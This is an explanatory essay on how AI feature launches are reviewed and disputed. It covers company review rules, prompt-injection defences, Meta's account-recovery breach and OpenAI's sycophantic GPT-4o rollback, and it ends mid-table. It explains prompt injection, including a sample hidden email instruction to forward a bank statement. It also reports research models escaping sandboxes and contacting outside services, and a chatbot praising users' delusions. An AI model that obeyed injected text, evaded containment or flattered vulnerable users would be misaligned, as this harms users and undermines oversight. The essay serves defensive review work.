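# How product teams and security reviewers settle disputes over shipping AI features

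## What a launch review is and why AI features strain it

A launch review is the set of checks a software feature must go through before a company releases it to users. Technology companies have long reviewed new features for security and privacy, and they now apply the same process to features that run on large language models. These programs learn from very large amounts of text and can write, answer questions and, increasingly, operate other software for a user. Sometimes reviewers conclude that a feature is not ready but the team that built it wants to release it anyway, and someone has to decide whether to release it.

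These disputes mostly happen in private. Outsiders learn about them from companies' published rules, leaked documents, court filings, interviews with employees, and postmortems, the accounts some companies write after a failure, explaining what happened and what will change.

### From design to release

Companies differ in the details and in what they call each step, but a typical launch goes through design, threat modelling, testing, review and staged release.

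At the design stage, the product team writes down what the feature will do. This team includes the managers, designers and engineers who build the feature and answer for its release date and use. For a language-model feature, the plan should also list what data the model can read and what actions it can take without human approval. Those two lists deserve the closest reading, because the model's access and permitted actions limit the damage it can do if it misbehaves.

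Threat modelling means listing the ways someone could attack the feature. Engineers, often with a security specialist, trace where data enters the system, who controls that data and what the system does with it. At each point they ask what an attacker could achieve. For an email assistant, they quickly find that anyone who knows the user's address can send text to the model.

Engineers then run ordinary software tests, in which a known input must produce a known output. They test the model itself by running large sets of prompts and scoring the answers. Some companies also bring in a red team, which attacks or misuses the system on purpose to find its weaknesses.

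Reviewers, whose job is to examine a feature for security, safety or privacy problems rather than to build or sell it, look at the results. They write up each problem and give it a severity rating, which usually determines how soon the team must fix it and whether it delays the release. A problem is a blocking finding if the company's rules require the team to fix it or obtain a formal exception before release.

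In a staged release, the company gives the feature to a small group first and then to more users if nothing goes wrong. The team may run an A/B test during the release, giving two versions to different groups of users and comparing how the groups behave. A/B tests are good at showing whether people use a feature but poor at detecting rare attacks.

The order of these steps affects how disputes go. If a problem turns up during design, the product team can redraw the plan. By the time of the review, the team may have already announced a date, in which case the same problem means a public delay.

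### What each role is rewarded for

Nobody in this process wants a breach, but companies reward people for different things. A product manager's standing usually depends on launches, usage and revenue. Engineers get credit for shipping features and designers for making them easy to use, which gives designers a reason to dislike extra warnings and confirmation boxes.

Security reviewers are accountable for break-ins and leaks. Privacy reviewers are accountable for how the company handles personal data and for any resulting trouble with regulators. Safety reviewers look for harm a feature could cause even when it works as designed, such as encouraging a user in a crisis to hurt themselves. Model-behaviour staff, a newer role, study how the model talks and acts, including whether it flatters people or refuses reasonable requests.

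Usage figures arrive within days of a launch, but no figure shows the breaches a reviewer prevented. A good reviewer can therefore look to the product team like someone who delays the launch by weeks and produces only paperwork. Reviewers also have some reason to ask for more than the risk warrants, because they bear little of the loss when they block a harmless feature.

### How a dispute can end

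If the product team and the reviewer cannot agree, one of them can escalate, which means passing the disagreement up to a more senior person. In some companies a reviewer holds a veto, a power to stop the release that the product team cannot override by itself; in others the reviewer only advises. Either way, the possible outcomes are much the same:

- The team fixes the problem and releases the corrected version.
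- The team reduces the feature's permissions, for example by letting an assistant draft emails but not send them.
- The company limits the release to fewer users, one country, or people who choose to switch the feature on.
- The company delays the release until it has a fix or better evidence.
- A named person accepts the risk. Risk acceptance is a recorded decision to release despite a known problem, and the record matters later if the problem does harm.
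- The company cancels the feature.

Companies often combine these. A team might remove one permission, release to a tenth of its users, and have a vice president accept the remaining risk.

### Why language-model features are harder to review

Most launch review procedures grew up around software that does the same thing every time. If an engineer fixes a bug in a payment form and the test passes, the bug is gone until someone changes the code. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so the same request can produce a good answer one time and a bad one the next, and users can phrase a request in more ways than any test could cover. Testing therefore gives the reviewer a failure rate, and a rule that flaws must be fixed before release is hard to apply when a flaw shows up in 2% of trials and that rate will probably never reach zero.

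The rate at which attacks succeed also depends on how and where one measures it. VentureBeat reported figures for Claude Opus 4.6, a model that the AI company Anthropic released in February 2026 and has since replaced. In a restricted coding environment, an attack that tried to hijack the model failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them. A product team and a reviewer could therefore quote very different numbers for the same model and both be accurate.

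When a company swaps in a newer model, the old review no longer describes the system, even if the feature's own code hasn't changed. Updates rarely improve everything at once. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a published summary of tests before release, reports that the model did better than its predecessor in long conversations about biological weapons but worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. Anthropic found that another model, Sonnet 5, refused malicious requests in coding tests much more reliably than the version before it, but also wrongly refused more legitimate ones. A team that had tuned its feature around the earlier model would need to test it again.

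Security reviewers worry most about the third difficulty, prompt injection, an attack in which the model follows instructions contained in text it reads, such as an email. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise the day's messages, one of which is from a stranger and includes a line telling the assistant to find the latest bank statement and forward it to an outside address. The assistant reads that line in the same stream of text as the user's request. If it treats the line as a command and has permission to send mail, it forwards the statement, and the user may never notice.

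Older software had a similar weakness. Attackers typed database commands into web forms, and some websites ran them. Engineers found a dependable fix: they sent commands and data to the database separately so that it could not confuse the two. Language models have no such separation. *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, The Decoder's report on OpenAI's December 2025 admission, explains that the models cannot reliably tell a user's legitimate instructions from injected ones.

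### How good the defences are in late 2026

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. They succeeded 8,648 times, about 3% of attempts, and hijacked every model at least once. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more resistant than weaker ones, so a team could not count on upgrading to a more capable model to solve the problem.

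Newer models have since replaced those. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, resisted attacks in all 129 scenarios of a web-browsing test, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. On a more general test, attackers with 15 tries succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for the previous model. Opus 5.5, released in September, matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test that Anthropic reported.

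The best result is for Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software, in auto mode, where an automated check approves or blocks the model's actions so that the user does not have to. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who has followed prompt injection closely, relayed in August that an outside firm made 720 attempts across 72 scenarios and none succeeded. That is a strong result, but it does not rule out a low success rate. If the true rate were 0.4%, 720 independent attempts would all fail about one time in twenty. These attempts were not independent, because they were drawn from only 72 scenarios, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. A 0.4% success rate may be negligible for a tool with a few thousand users, but a mail service that receives thousands of attacks a week would leak data regularly.

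Attackers also change their methods. Later that month the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a way to bypass auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time. It relied on a planted file that the agent's own code would run, so it was arguably not prompt injection, and a defence against injected instructions would have had little to detect. Both Rehberger and Willison concluded that people should run such agents in a sandbox, a closed environment with limited access to files, passwords and the internet.

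That advice asks reviewers to focus on what the model can reach rather than what it will do. Anthropic took the same position on its own products in a document that Willison (2026) had praised in May, arguing that a password that never enters the sandbox cannot leak from it, no matter who or what caused the attempt. Willison also described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork that shows how hard it is to set such limits. The assistant could send email without approval, but only to the user's own inbox. Those messages could contain images that loaded from outside websites, and when the user opened one, the image request could send private links to the user's files to an attacker.

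Asking the user to approve each risky action is a common compromise, but it may be weaker than it looks. In a study for Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent, and partway through each session the researchers replaced one ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Auto mode would have blocked 89% of those commands. The testers were developers working on code, and people might take more care over their own email. Still, anyone who proposes a confirmation box to resolve a blocking finding should test how often users read it.

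### Meta's support assistant

In spring 2026, attackers took over thousands of Instagram accounts, in many cases by asking a support chatbot for access. Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, had a good reason to build the chatbot, because people who lose an account often struggle to get help. In *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025), Meta said that the success rate for recovering hacked accounts in the US and Canada had risen by more than 30% that year, and gave AI part of the credit.

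Meta's assistant could act for users as well as advise them. Meta (2026) announced a worldwide rollout in March and said the assistant could reset passwords, change privacy settings and update profiles, among other tasks, first on Facebook and later on Instagram. Help for people who could not log in to either service began with "select cases in the US and Canada", so Meta was releasing that part in stages.

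Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, describes a failure in Instagram's account recovery. A person locked out of an account could ask an AI-assisted tool to email a password-reset link. The system should have checked that the email address belonged to the account, but because of a bug in what Meta called "a separate code path", it sent links to whatever address the person supplied. An attacker could then set a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code sent to a phone. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the attackers said their method failed on accounts with that protection.

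Meta says the tool "functioned as intended" and that the fault lay in the checks behind it. Willison partly agreed, because he thought the attack hardly counted as prompt injection. Nobody had hidden any instructions, and the attacker simply asked for what they wanted. But he blamed the decision to let a chatbot complete an account recovery in one conversation. The two explanations are compatible. A recovery tool exists to help people who cannot prove who they are in the usual way, and an attacker looks exactly like one of them. A check outside the model therefore needed to block the request, and in this case none did.

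The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 20,225 people affected, a start date of 17 April and a discovery date of 31 May. Meta described its counts as upper bounds because some of the people who reset a password may have been the real owners. Isaac and Tan's *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (2026) reports that internal documents gave a larger figure, about 34,000, for accounts affected in any way. The attackers changed the user names on more than 3,500 of them. If the faulty tool was part of the staged rollout, as seems likely, staging did little to expose the flaw, which went unnoticed for 44 days. Staged release works best on failures that users complain about, and attackers have no reason to report a flaw they are using to steal accounts.

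Meta disabled the tool on the day it discovered the attacks and promised to fix the email check before bringing it back. According to the documents that Isaac and Tan saw, staff also agreed to pause one experiment, a chat for people who had forgotten their Instagram password, and to leave every other product running.

Isaac and Tan report no objection from a reviewer before launch, and it is not publicly known whether a reviewer ever examined the email check. Computing's *Meta AI flaw allowed hackers to seize Instagram accounts, company confirms* offers the closest thing to an explanation based on incentives. It quotes the technology writer Gergely Orosz, who is outside the company and thought that Instagram's engineers were overusing AI and had "no incentives" to care about security. He may be right, but that is one observer's opinion, and the case is much better evidence about permissions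 than about how Meta settles arguments.

### An invented example: the email assistant

Suppose a company is about to release an email assistant that can read a user's mailbox and send messages. The figures here are invented. The assistant will have 1 million users, and each week 1 in 1,000 of them will receive a hostile email that tries to hijack the assistant. If 2% of those 1,000 attacks succeed, about 20 users a week will have private mail leaked.

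The security reviewer files a blocking finding, so the product team adds a confirmation step before the assistant sends anything to a new address. Tests suggest this stops three quarters of the successful attacks, which leaves about 5 leaks a week, or 260 a year. The product manager and the reviewer both accept these numbers.

The product manager wants to release the feature, arguing that five leaks a week among a million people is a weekly risk of 1 in 200,000 per person. No mail product has ever been perfectly safe, the manager says, and users already lose mail to scams unrelated to the assistant. The manager also argues that the feature would save many people time every day, and that they go without those savings for each month of delay.

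The reviewer focuses on the 260 people a year whose private mail will leak because of a problem the company already knew about. A leak can't be undone, and the affected users never agreed to the tradeoff. The reviewer also doubts that the figures will last, because they describe attackers who have not yet had a reason to study this assistant. Instructions for the Meta attack spread on Telegram. If something similar happened here and hostile emails became ten times as common, the 5 leaks would become 50. The confirmation step could also become less effective. If users came to refuse only 13.6% of dangerous requests, like the testers in Anthropic's study, about 17 of the original 20 leaks would get through.

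The product manager and the reviewer might try to settle the dispute with a limited release to 10,000 users for four weeks. At the agreed rates, that trial would produce 0.2 leaks on average, with about a four in five chance of none. Both expect a clean result, so it would hardly change either one's mind. Cutting the assistant's permissions would help more. If it could only draft messages and could not load anything from outside, it would leak very little, but sending mail may be the reason people wanted it.

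Better measurement could settle part of this, such as how often users read the confirmation box. But two competent people can look at the same five leaks and still disagree about how many leaks a week are acceptable in exchange for a useful product. The outcome then depends on which of them, or who above them, has the power to decide.

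## Who can stop a launch according to company rules

Several companies publish their rules for reviewing AI models or new software. These rules set out who may object to a release, who decides, and sometimes who can reverse the decision. They are good evidence of who has formal authority, but not of how people use it. A reviewer may have a veto and never risk using it, and another who can only advise may win most arguments because the chief executive trusts them.

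### Five kinds of power

Someone who can "stop a launch" may hold any of five powers:

- A veto blocks the release, whatever the product team wants.
- A right to escalate guarantees a hearing higher up, though the launch may not wait for the answer.
- Advice gets the reviewer a hearing. The person who decides can listen and then release anyway.
- Sign-off belongs to whoever accepts the risk. The release needs that person's name on it, but the person is often an executive who also wants the launch.
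- Control of a technical switch lets someone turn a feature off, or lets an automated check refuse the code, without first winning an argument.

In the invented dispute over the email assistant, the company expected 260 leaks a year. A reviewer with a veto could block the launch until the assistant only drafted messages. A reviewer with a right to escalate could make sure a vice president heard the estimate, and if the rules required sign-off, the vice president would have to accept the expected leaks in writing. An adviser could put the estimate in a memo. An engineer who controlled the switch could turn off sending on the night the leaks began.

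Most vetoes turn out to be partial, because somebody higher up can reverse them. It then matters who has to go and ask.

### Microsoft's reviewers and the executives above them

Since 2004 Microsoft has required its product teams to follow the Security Development Lifecycle, a set of security practices that runs from design to release. Its 2010 guide, *Simplified Implementation of the Microsoft SDL*, gives a procedure for disagreements. Early in a project the team sets a "bug bar", the severity rating at which a flaw blocks release. A security adviser reviews the finished product against that bar. The product can pass outright or with exceptions that the team must fix in the next version. If the adviser and the team cannot agree, the adviser cannot approve the product and the team cannot release it. The team must then fix the problem or ask executives to decide.

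The adviser therefore has a veto over the team but not over the executives. This still helps the adviser, because the product team has to explain to an executive why it wants to release software with a known flaw. Reviewers who can only escalate have to start that conversation themselves, usually close to the launch date. Microsoft has since moved towards continuous checks, so the final review may no longer be a single event.

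AI features can also go through a separate review for social harm. Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a submission to an international reporting scheme, defines "sensitive uses" as those that could significantly affect people's life opportunities, physical safety or human rights. Teams must notify Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI about these uses and complete additional governance steps. The definition does not specify who makes the final decision. It also relies on teams to recognise that their own features are sensitive, and a team building an email assistant might reasonably think it isn't.

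Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board for the most capable models. In a 2023 response to the UK government, Microsoft said the two companies had established the board's processes in 2021 and had defined capability thresholds that trigger a review before a model's "first release or downstream deployment". It said they had used the process for several models, including GPT-4. The arrangement was strong on paper because it included people from both companies, but surveys of software teams raise doubts about whether approval boards make releases safer.

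### OpenAI's advisers, chief executive and board

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) assigns each role more explicitly. It covers models that might contribute to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or serious injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

Before a release, OpenAI staff test what the model can do in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research, and compile the results into a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, which judges whether the model has crossed a danger threshold. If it has, staff write a Safeguards Report that covers the ways the harm could happen, the protections against each, how well they work, and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or propose different conditions. OpenAI asks the group to keep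 its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

The group only advises. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. This leadership can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster", in the framework's word. Leadership chooses the group's chair and appoints its members for one-year terms, so a member who keeps objecting to leadership's decisions depends on leadership for reappointment.

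OpenAI requires the group's decisions and reasoning to be documented. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, except for highly sensitive material. This gives a dissenting reviewer some protection, because there will be a record if the chief executive overrules the group.

OpenAI's board can overrule its chief executive on a launch. *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) gives the board's Safety and Security Committee, along with the full board, authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed. A year later, the committee's power became part of an agreement with California and Delaware over OpenAI's restructuring. Under that agreement, the committee stays with the nonprofit that controls the company and can halt a release "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit" it (Delaware News, 2025). On safety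 and security questions, directors of the new for-profit company may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, considers that duty the most important of the 20 concessions the two states obtained.

OpenAI's committee has the strongest veto in any of these companies' rules, because it does not have to show that anyone broke a rule and OpenAI cannot quietly remove the power. In November 2025 its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted a release, saying its proceedings are confidential.

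In May 2026, OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document aimed at regulators. Under this framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. OpenAI judges what is acceptable, but it must write down why, including the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would stop holding. Recording those conditions is more useful than a signature because a reviewer can reopen the decision when one of them occurs, without first having to prove that the decision was wrong at the time. For example, a reviewer could do this if the justification assumed that attackers had no reliable way around a safeguard and someone then published one.

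### New reviews at each stage

In July 2026 a research model at OpenAI escaped its isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A review before public release could not have prevented this, because OpenAI had no plan to release the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes a procedure that starts earlier.

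*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report by 日本時事新聞, describes an OpenAI safety document that divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. Internal deployment is a large step because staff then use the model in ordinary work and it can reach the internet, internal messages, source code and company infrastructure. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or hold back the release. The Safety Advisory Group may examine decisions at each stage, and the board committee oversees those decisions.

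The evidence should eventually take the form of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, like those used in aviation. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, proposes requiring safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, continues. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star", so reviewers can demand a document now but cannot yet hold it to a settled standard. Even so, a safety case requires the team to argue that the model is safe, whereas without one a reviewer would have to show that it is dangerous.

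OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has more authority over disclosing safety incidents than over launches. Any employee can propose that the company disclose an incident, and 日本時事新聞 reports that the group decides when people disagree.

OpenAI has already applied its toughest stopping rule. Under the 2025 framework, if a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, it concluded that its Astra model might be at that level. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning and put its largest training run on hold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating and set out the stronger safeguards the model would need. The rule delayed OpenAI, but OpenAI wanted to continue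 and also decided when it had met the condition for doing so.

OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework, most of which it had drafted in 2023. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team behind the framework, but OpenAI denies this (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Most disputes about features fall outside these rules, though. The email assistant's 260 leaks a year are far below the threshold of thousands of deaths, and also far below the governance framework's lower threshold, which includes incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in losses. A significant new feature can trigger another review of an existing model, but only if it plausibly brings the model to a danger threshold that earlier safeguards did not address. OpenAI has separately promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a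 launch. Apart from that promise, a reviewer worried about leaked email would have to rely on procedures that these frameworks do not describe.

### Anthropic's changing commitment to pause

Anthropic's policy shows how much a company can change its own stopping rule. The first version, from 2023, defined capability levels and the protections each required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. A reviewer could have cited that commitment without having to persuade anyone that a pause was justified.

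The policy also created a Responsible Scaling Officer to oversee it. Under version 2.2, from May 2025, that officer and the chief executive decided whether the protections were sufficient. They had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors, before going ahead.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's "voluntary framework", released in February 2026, no longer committed the company to pausing regardless of what its competitors did (Anthropic, 2026). The company argued that stopping alone would achieve little if less careful developers carried on. That may be right about the world as a whole, but the change puts an internal reviewer in a weaker position, because the reviewer must now argue about competitors as well as the model.

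Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current text, took effect on 8 July. It separates recommendations for the whole industry from Anthropic's own safety roadmap and puts its commitments related to competitors in an appendix. Much of the procedure concerns Risk Reports, including how Anthropic publishes and redacts them and how it selects outside reviewers and gives them access. Outsiders can check a published report, which they cannot do with a private veto. But a report alone cannot stop a launch, and if an outside reviewer finds a serious gap, someone inside Anthropic still has to act on it.

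Anthropic also revises the policy often. It replaced version 3.3, dated 26 May, after six weeks. Frequent revision is sensible when models change this quickly, but anyone who relies on the policy in a dispute has to check which version applies.

### Switches in the software

GitLab, which makes a platform for writing and releasing software, publishes much of its internal handbook. Its rules address ordinary features more directly than the AI developers' policies do, and GitLab enforces many of its rules through software.

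GitLab's *AI Security Working Group* (2025) brings together engineers and security staff, with two security managers and the vice president for AI engineering as sponsors. Its goals include two automated checks on each proposed change to GitLab's code. One would give the author security advice, which the author could ignore. The other would block any change to an AI product that did not meet the company's secure-development standards.

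An automated block can stop a launch without anyone needing the courage to do it. It can catch code that passes untrusted text to a model without a required filter, but it cannot determine whether an assistant should be allowed to send email at all. The people who write the standards, or can grant exceptions to them, ultimately decide what gets blocked.

The release process adds a second switch. GitLab's *Security Policies* page describes how one product group normally releases a large feature in three stages. The code sits behind a feature flag, a setting that turns the feature on or off:

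1. As an experiment, the feature works but its flag is off by default.
2. In beta, the group turns it on for selected customers or projects.
3. At general availability, the flag is on by default, and the group has tested and documented the feature.

The group keeps its remaining tasks in an ordered list that includes rolling out the flag. It must finish every task above the rollout before release, while tasks below it can wait. If someone finds a bug before the flag is turned on by default, the group assesses the bug's impact and either keeps it with the release tasks or moves it to a follow-up list. A reviewer's objection can therefore stop blocking the release when someone moves it below the rollout task. Nobody has to overrule the reviewer or record that they accept the risk, although colleagues can see where the item went if the list is shared.

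GitLab reorganised its security staff in August 2026 and created a permanent group to secure its "AI working environment" (GitLab, *AI Security*, 2026). The group still had no engineering manager when GitLab posted the page describing it.

OpenAI built a much larger shutdown system, Control Room, after another escape. On 20 September an agent in training found a flaw in its network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking 3 minutes later, but the work did not stop until 2.5 hours had passed, 日本時事新聞 reports. Control Room can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researchers' own programs have no stop function. This removes most of the mechanical delay, but someone still has to give the order, and a person who fears blame for interrupting an expensive training run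 may take longer than 35 seconds to decide.

The table sets out the main arrangements.

| Company and procedure | Who reviews | Who decides | Who can overrule | What the company records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Security Development Lifecycle (2010 guide) | Security adviser | The adviser, unless the team escalates | Executives | Exceptions, to fix in the next version |
| Microsoft, sensitive uses | Office of Responsible AI | Not named in the public definition | Not named in the public definition | The team's notification |
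| Microsoft and OpenAI, Deployment Safety Board (2023 account) | Joint board | Joint board | Not named in that account | Not named in that account |
| OpenAI, severe risks | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or delegate | Board; its committee can halt a release | Test reports, the group's reasoning, and why the risk is acceptable |
| Anthropic, catastrophic risks | Internal staff and outside reviewers | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, under version 2.2 | Board and trust had to be told first, under version 2.2 | Risk Reports, with redactions |
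| GitLab, product features | Engineers, security staff and automated checks | The group building the feature | Whoever controls the flag or the blocking standard | Ordered list of tasks and bugs |

### Google's error budget

*Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a book by Google engineers, describes how the company found a way to settle some launch disputes before they start. The method addressed an older argument between developers who wanted to release new features quickly and engineers who had to keep services running. Any release might break something, so those engineers had good reason to resist every one.

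An error budget turns this into a calculation:

1. The company chooses a reliability target, such as a service that works 99.9% of the time.
2. It subtracts the target from 100%. The remaining 0.1% is the budget, the amount of failure it will tolerate.
3. It converts that into time. Thirty days contain 43,200 minutes, and 0.1% of that is 43.2 minutes.
4. A monitoring system that neither side controls measures every failure and deducts it.
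5. While some budget remains, the developers may release new features. Once they have spent it, feature releases stop until the service is back within its target.

If three faulty releases cause outages of 10, 15 and 20 minutes, the 45-minute total exceeds the budget of 43.2 minutes and releases stop. Once the 10-minute outage is more than 30 days old, it no longer counts. The total falls to 35 minutes, which is 8.2 minutes under the budget, and releases can resume.

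The rule restrains both developers and reliability engineers. Releases stop once failures use up the 43 minutes the company has agreed to accept, so developers have a reason to test their code and the engineers don't need a veto. The engineers also can't demand perfection, because the company has already accepted some failure.

Google's sample error budget policy in *The Site Reliability Workbook* (2018) uses a four-week period and allows urgent and security fixes during a freeze. People can still disagree about the calculation, and the policy sends those disputes to the chief technology officer. But it is easier for an executive to decide whether an outage counts than to weigh a popular feature against a vague danger.

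### Could a company budget for prompt injection?

Using this method for the email assistant would cause several problems. At 5 leaks a week, the company expects about 21 in 30 days, so it might set a budget of 25 and stop releases if the count goes higher.

Companies notice outages almost immediately, but a user whose assistant has forwarded a bank statement may never find out. If the company detects one leak in ten, it will record about 2 in a normal month. By the time it has recorded 25, about 250 people will have had private mail leaked.

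A working attack also spreads among attackers, as the one on Meta's account-recovery tool did, and could use up a month's error budget in an afternoon. An outage, by contrast, does not usually make the next one more likely.

Stopping releases would not help much either. A freeze helps a service that keeps breaking because new code is usually the cause, but the assistant would stay open to attack as long as it could read strangers' mail and send messages. A useful rule would have to switch off one of those permissions when the budget ran out.

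Leaks also raise a question of fairness. An outage disrupts many people for a few minutes each, while a leak does most of its harm to one person, who cannot undo it. A reviewer may think it is wrong to treat 25 leaks as an allowance to use up, and no calculation will settle whether it is.

A budget for test results would work better. Before building the feature, the product team and the reviewer could agree that no more than 1 in 1,000 attacks may succeed in a fixed test, and that the assistant loses its permission to send mail if it fails the test. To be 95% confident of meeting that limit, the team would need about 3,000 independent attempts with no successes. They would also have to agree in advance how skilled the attackers are and how many tries each one gets, since both strongly affect the result. They would need to test again whenever the model or the known attacks changed. The team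 and the reviewer would still have to decide how many leaks are acceptable, but they would do so before a launch date was at stake.

### Meta's automated risk reviews

Meta planned to speed up reviews by automating up to 90% of its product risk assessments, according to internal documents NPR reported on in May 2025. Previously, staff who specialised in privacy and other harms had to approve many changes before release. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an immediate decision, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then confirms that it has met those requirements.

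Meta wanted faster decisions. It said it was automating only low-risk ones, would keep human experts for new or complicated questions, and would audit the automated results. There is a reasonable case for this, because time spent reviewing changes to button colours leaves less time for reviewing a chatbot that can reset passwords, and a consistent questionnaire may catch things that a tired reviewer misses.

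According to NPR, however, the documents also showed that Meta was considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Zvika Krieger, Meta's former director of responsible innovation, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company does not mainly judge them on privacy. He said earlier self-assessments had sometimes become box-ticking exercises. A former executive, whom NPR did not name, expected that launching faster with less scrutiny would create more risk.

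Both sides could be right about most launches and still disagree about the plan, because the outcome depends on how the system sorts them. Suppose 1,000 changes include 20 dangerous ones, and the questionnaire sends 15 of those to a human reviewer. The system will have handled nearly every change correctly, but 5 dangerous ones will still launch without human review. The product team that wants to launch also answers the questionnaire. Meta therefore took away reviewers' veto over most changes and replaced it with something close to sign-off by the product team.

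In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation, and Michel Protti, the executive in charge of privacy compliance, told staff that the company was replacing individual manual reviews with a more consistent, automated process. No public evidence connects this change to the account thefts of spring 2026.

### The GPT-4 trial in India

The Deployment Safety Board is the best case for comparing a published rule with what a company did. In February 2023 Microsoft launched a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. Semafor reported that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, had said the company thoroughly assessed the technology before release. The chatbot soon began giving strange and hostile replies in long conversations, and Microsoft limited conversations to five turns. That month Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reported that Microsoft had been testing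 a version in public since November, and that similar problems had already appeared.

In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times he had heard that the Indian trial went ahead without the joint board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the trial had used GPT-4. It later confirmed that small tests had included results from an early version of the model, and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand.

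The New Yorker returned to the story in April 2026 with an investigation based on more than 100 interviews and internal documents. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises the magazine's account that OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft proceeded without clearance. Microsoft's confirmation is the most reliable part of the account, because the company had good reason to maintain its denial. The claim about OpenAI's advice rests on the magazine's reporting.

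This does not necessarily contradict Microsoft's 2023 statement that the companies had used the board's process for GPT-4. They could have reviewed the model after people in India had used it but before its official launch. The board's rule applied to a "first release or downstream deployment", and a team running a small experiment in Bing might say that it had not released anything, even though people were using the model.

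The board also had no technical means of blocking the trial. Microsoft ran Bing, so it could start the trial whether or not OpenAI agreed, and the board could object only if someone told it about the trial. A rule that defined any test on members of the public as a release would have made the trial subject to the board's approval. Enforcing that requirement would have taken a technical block that kept Bing from connecting to a new model until the board had recorded its approval.

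## OpenAI's account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, went through a launch review, unlike Microsoft's Indian trial, which ran before the joint board had reviewed it. Some model-behaviour staff who reviewed the update thought the model's behaviour was off, but OpenAI released it anyway and began withdrawing it four days later. These reviewers seem to have been able to advise on the launch but not to stop it.

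OpenAI published a short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April, admitting that it had focused too much on short-term feedback from users. Its postmortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May and covers the training, the tests and the launch decision in much more detail. In a commentary with the same title as the postmortem, Willison (2025) found the first post thin but compared the second to a good postmortem of a service outage.

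### From release to rollback

OpenAI started releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff monitored early results over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with a user's messages, to reduce the damage quickly. On Monday 28 April they began returning all users to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

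OpenAI says the sycophantic model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects examples that users reported. ChatGPT praised a plan to sell excrement on a stick. When someone wrote that they had stopped taking their medication and could hear radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT told them it was proud of them. Another user said that after an hour's conversation it insisted they were a divine messenger.

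People soon began baiting ChatGPT to see how far it would go, so these examples are poor evidence of how often it behaved this way. But 500 million people used it each week, so even a rare response of the second kind could reach many people who were ill.

### Which tests could block the launch

OpenAI makes updates like this by testing many small changes separately, combining them into one model and evaluating the result. Its postmortem describes the checks it used that spring.

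| Check | What it covered | Could it block a launch? | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|---|
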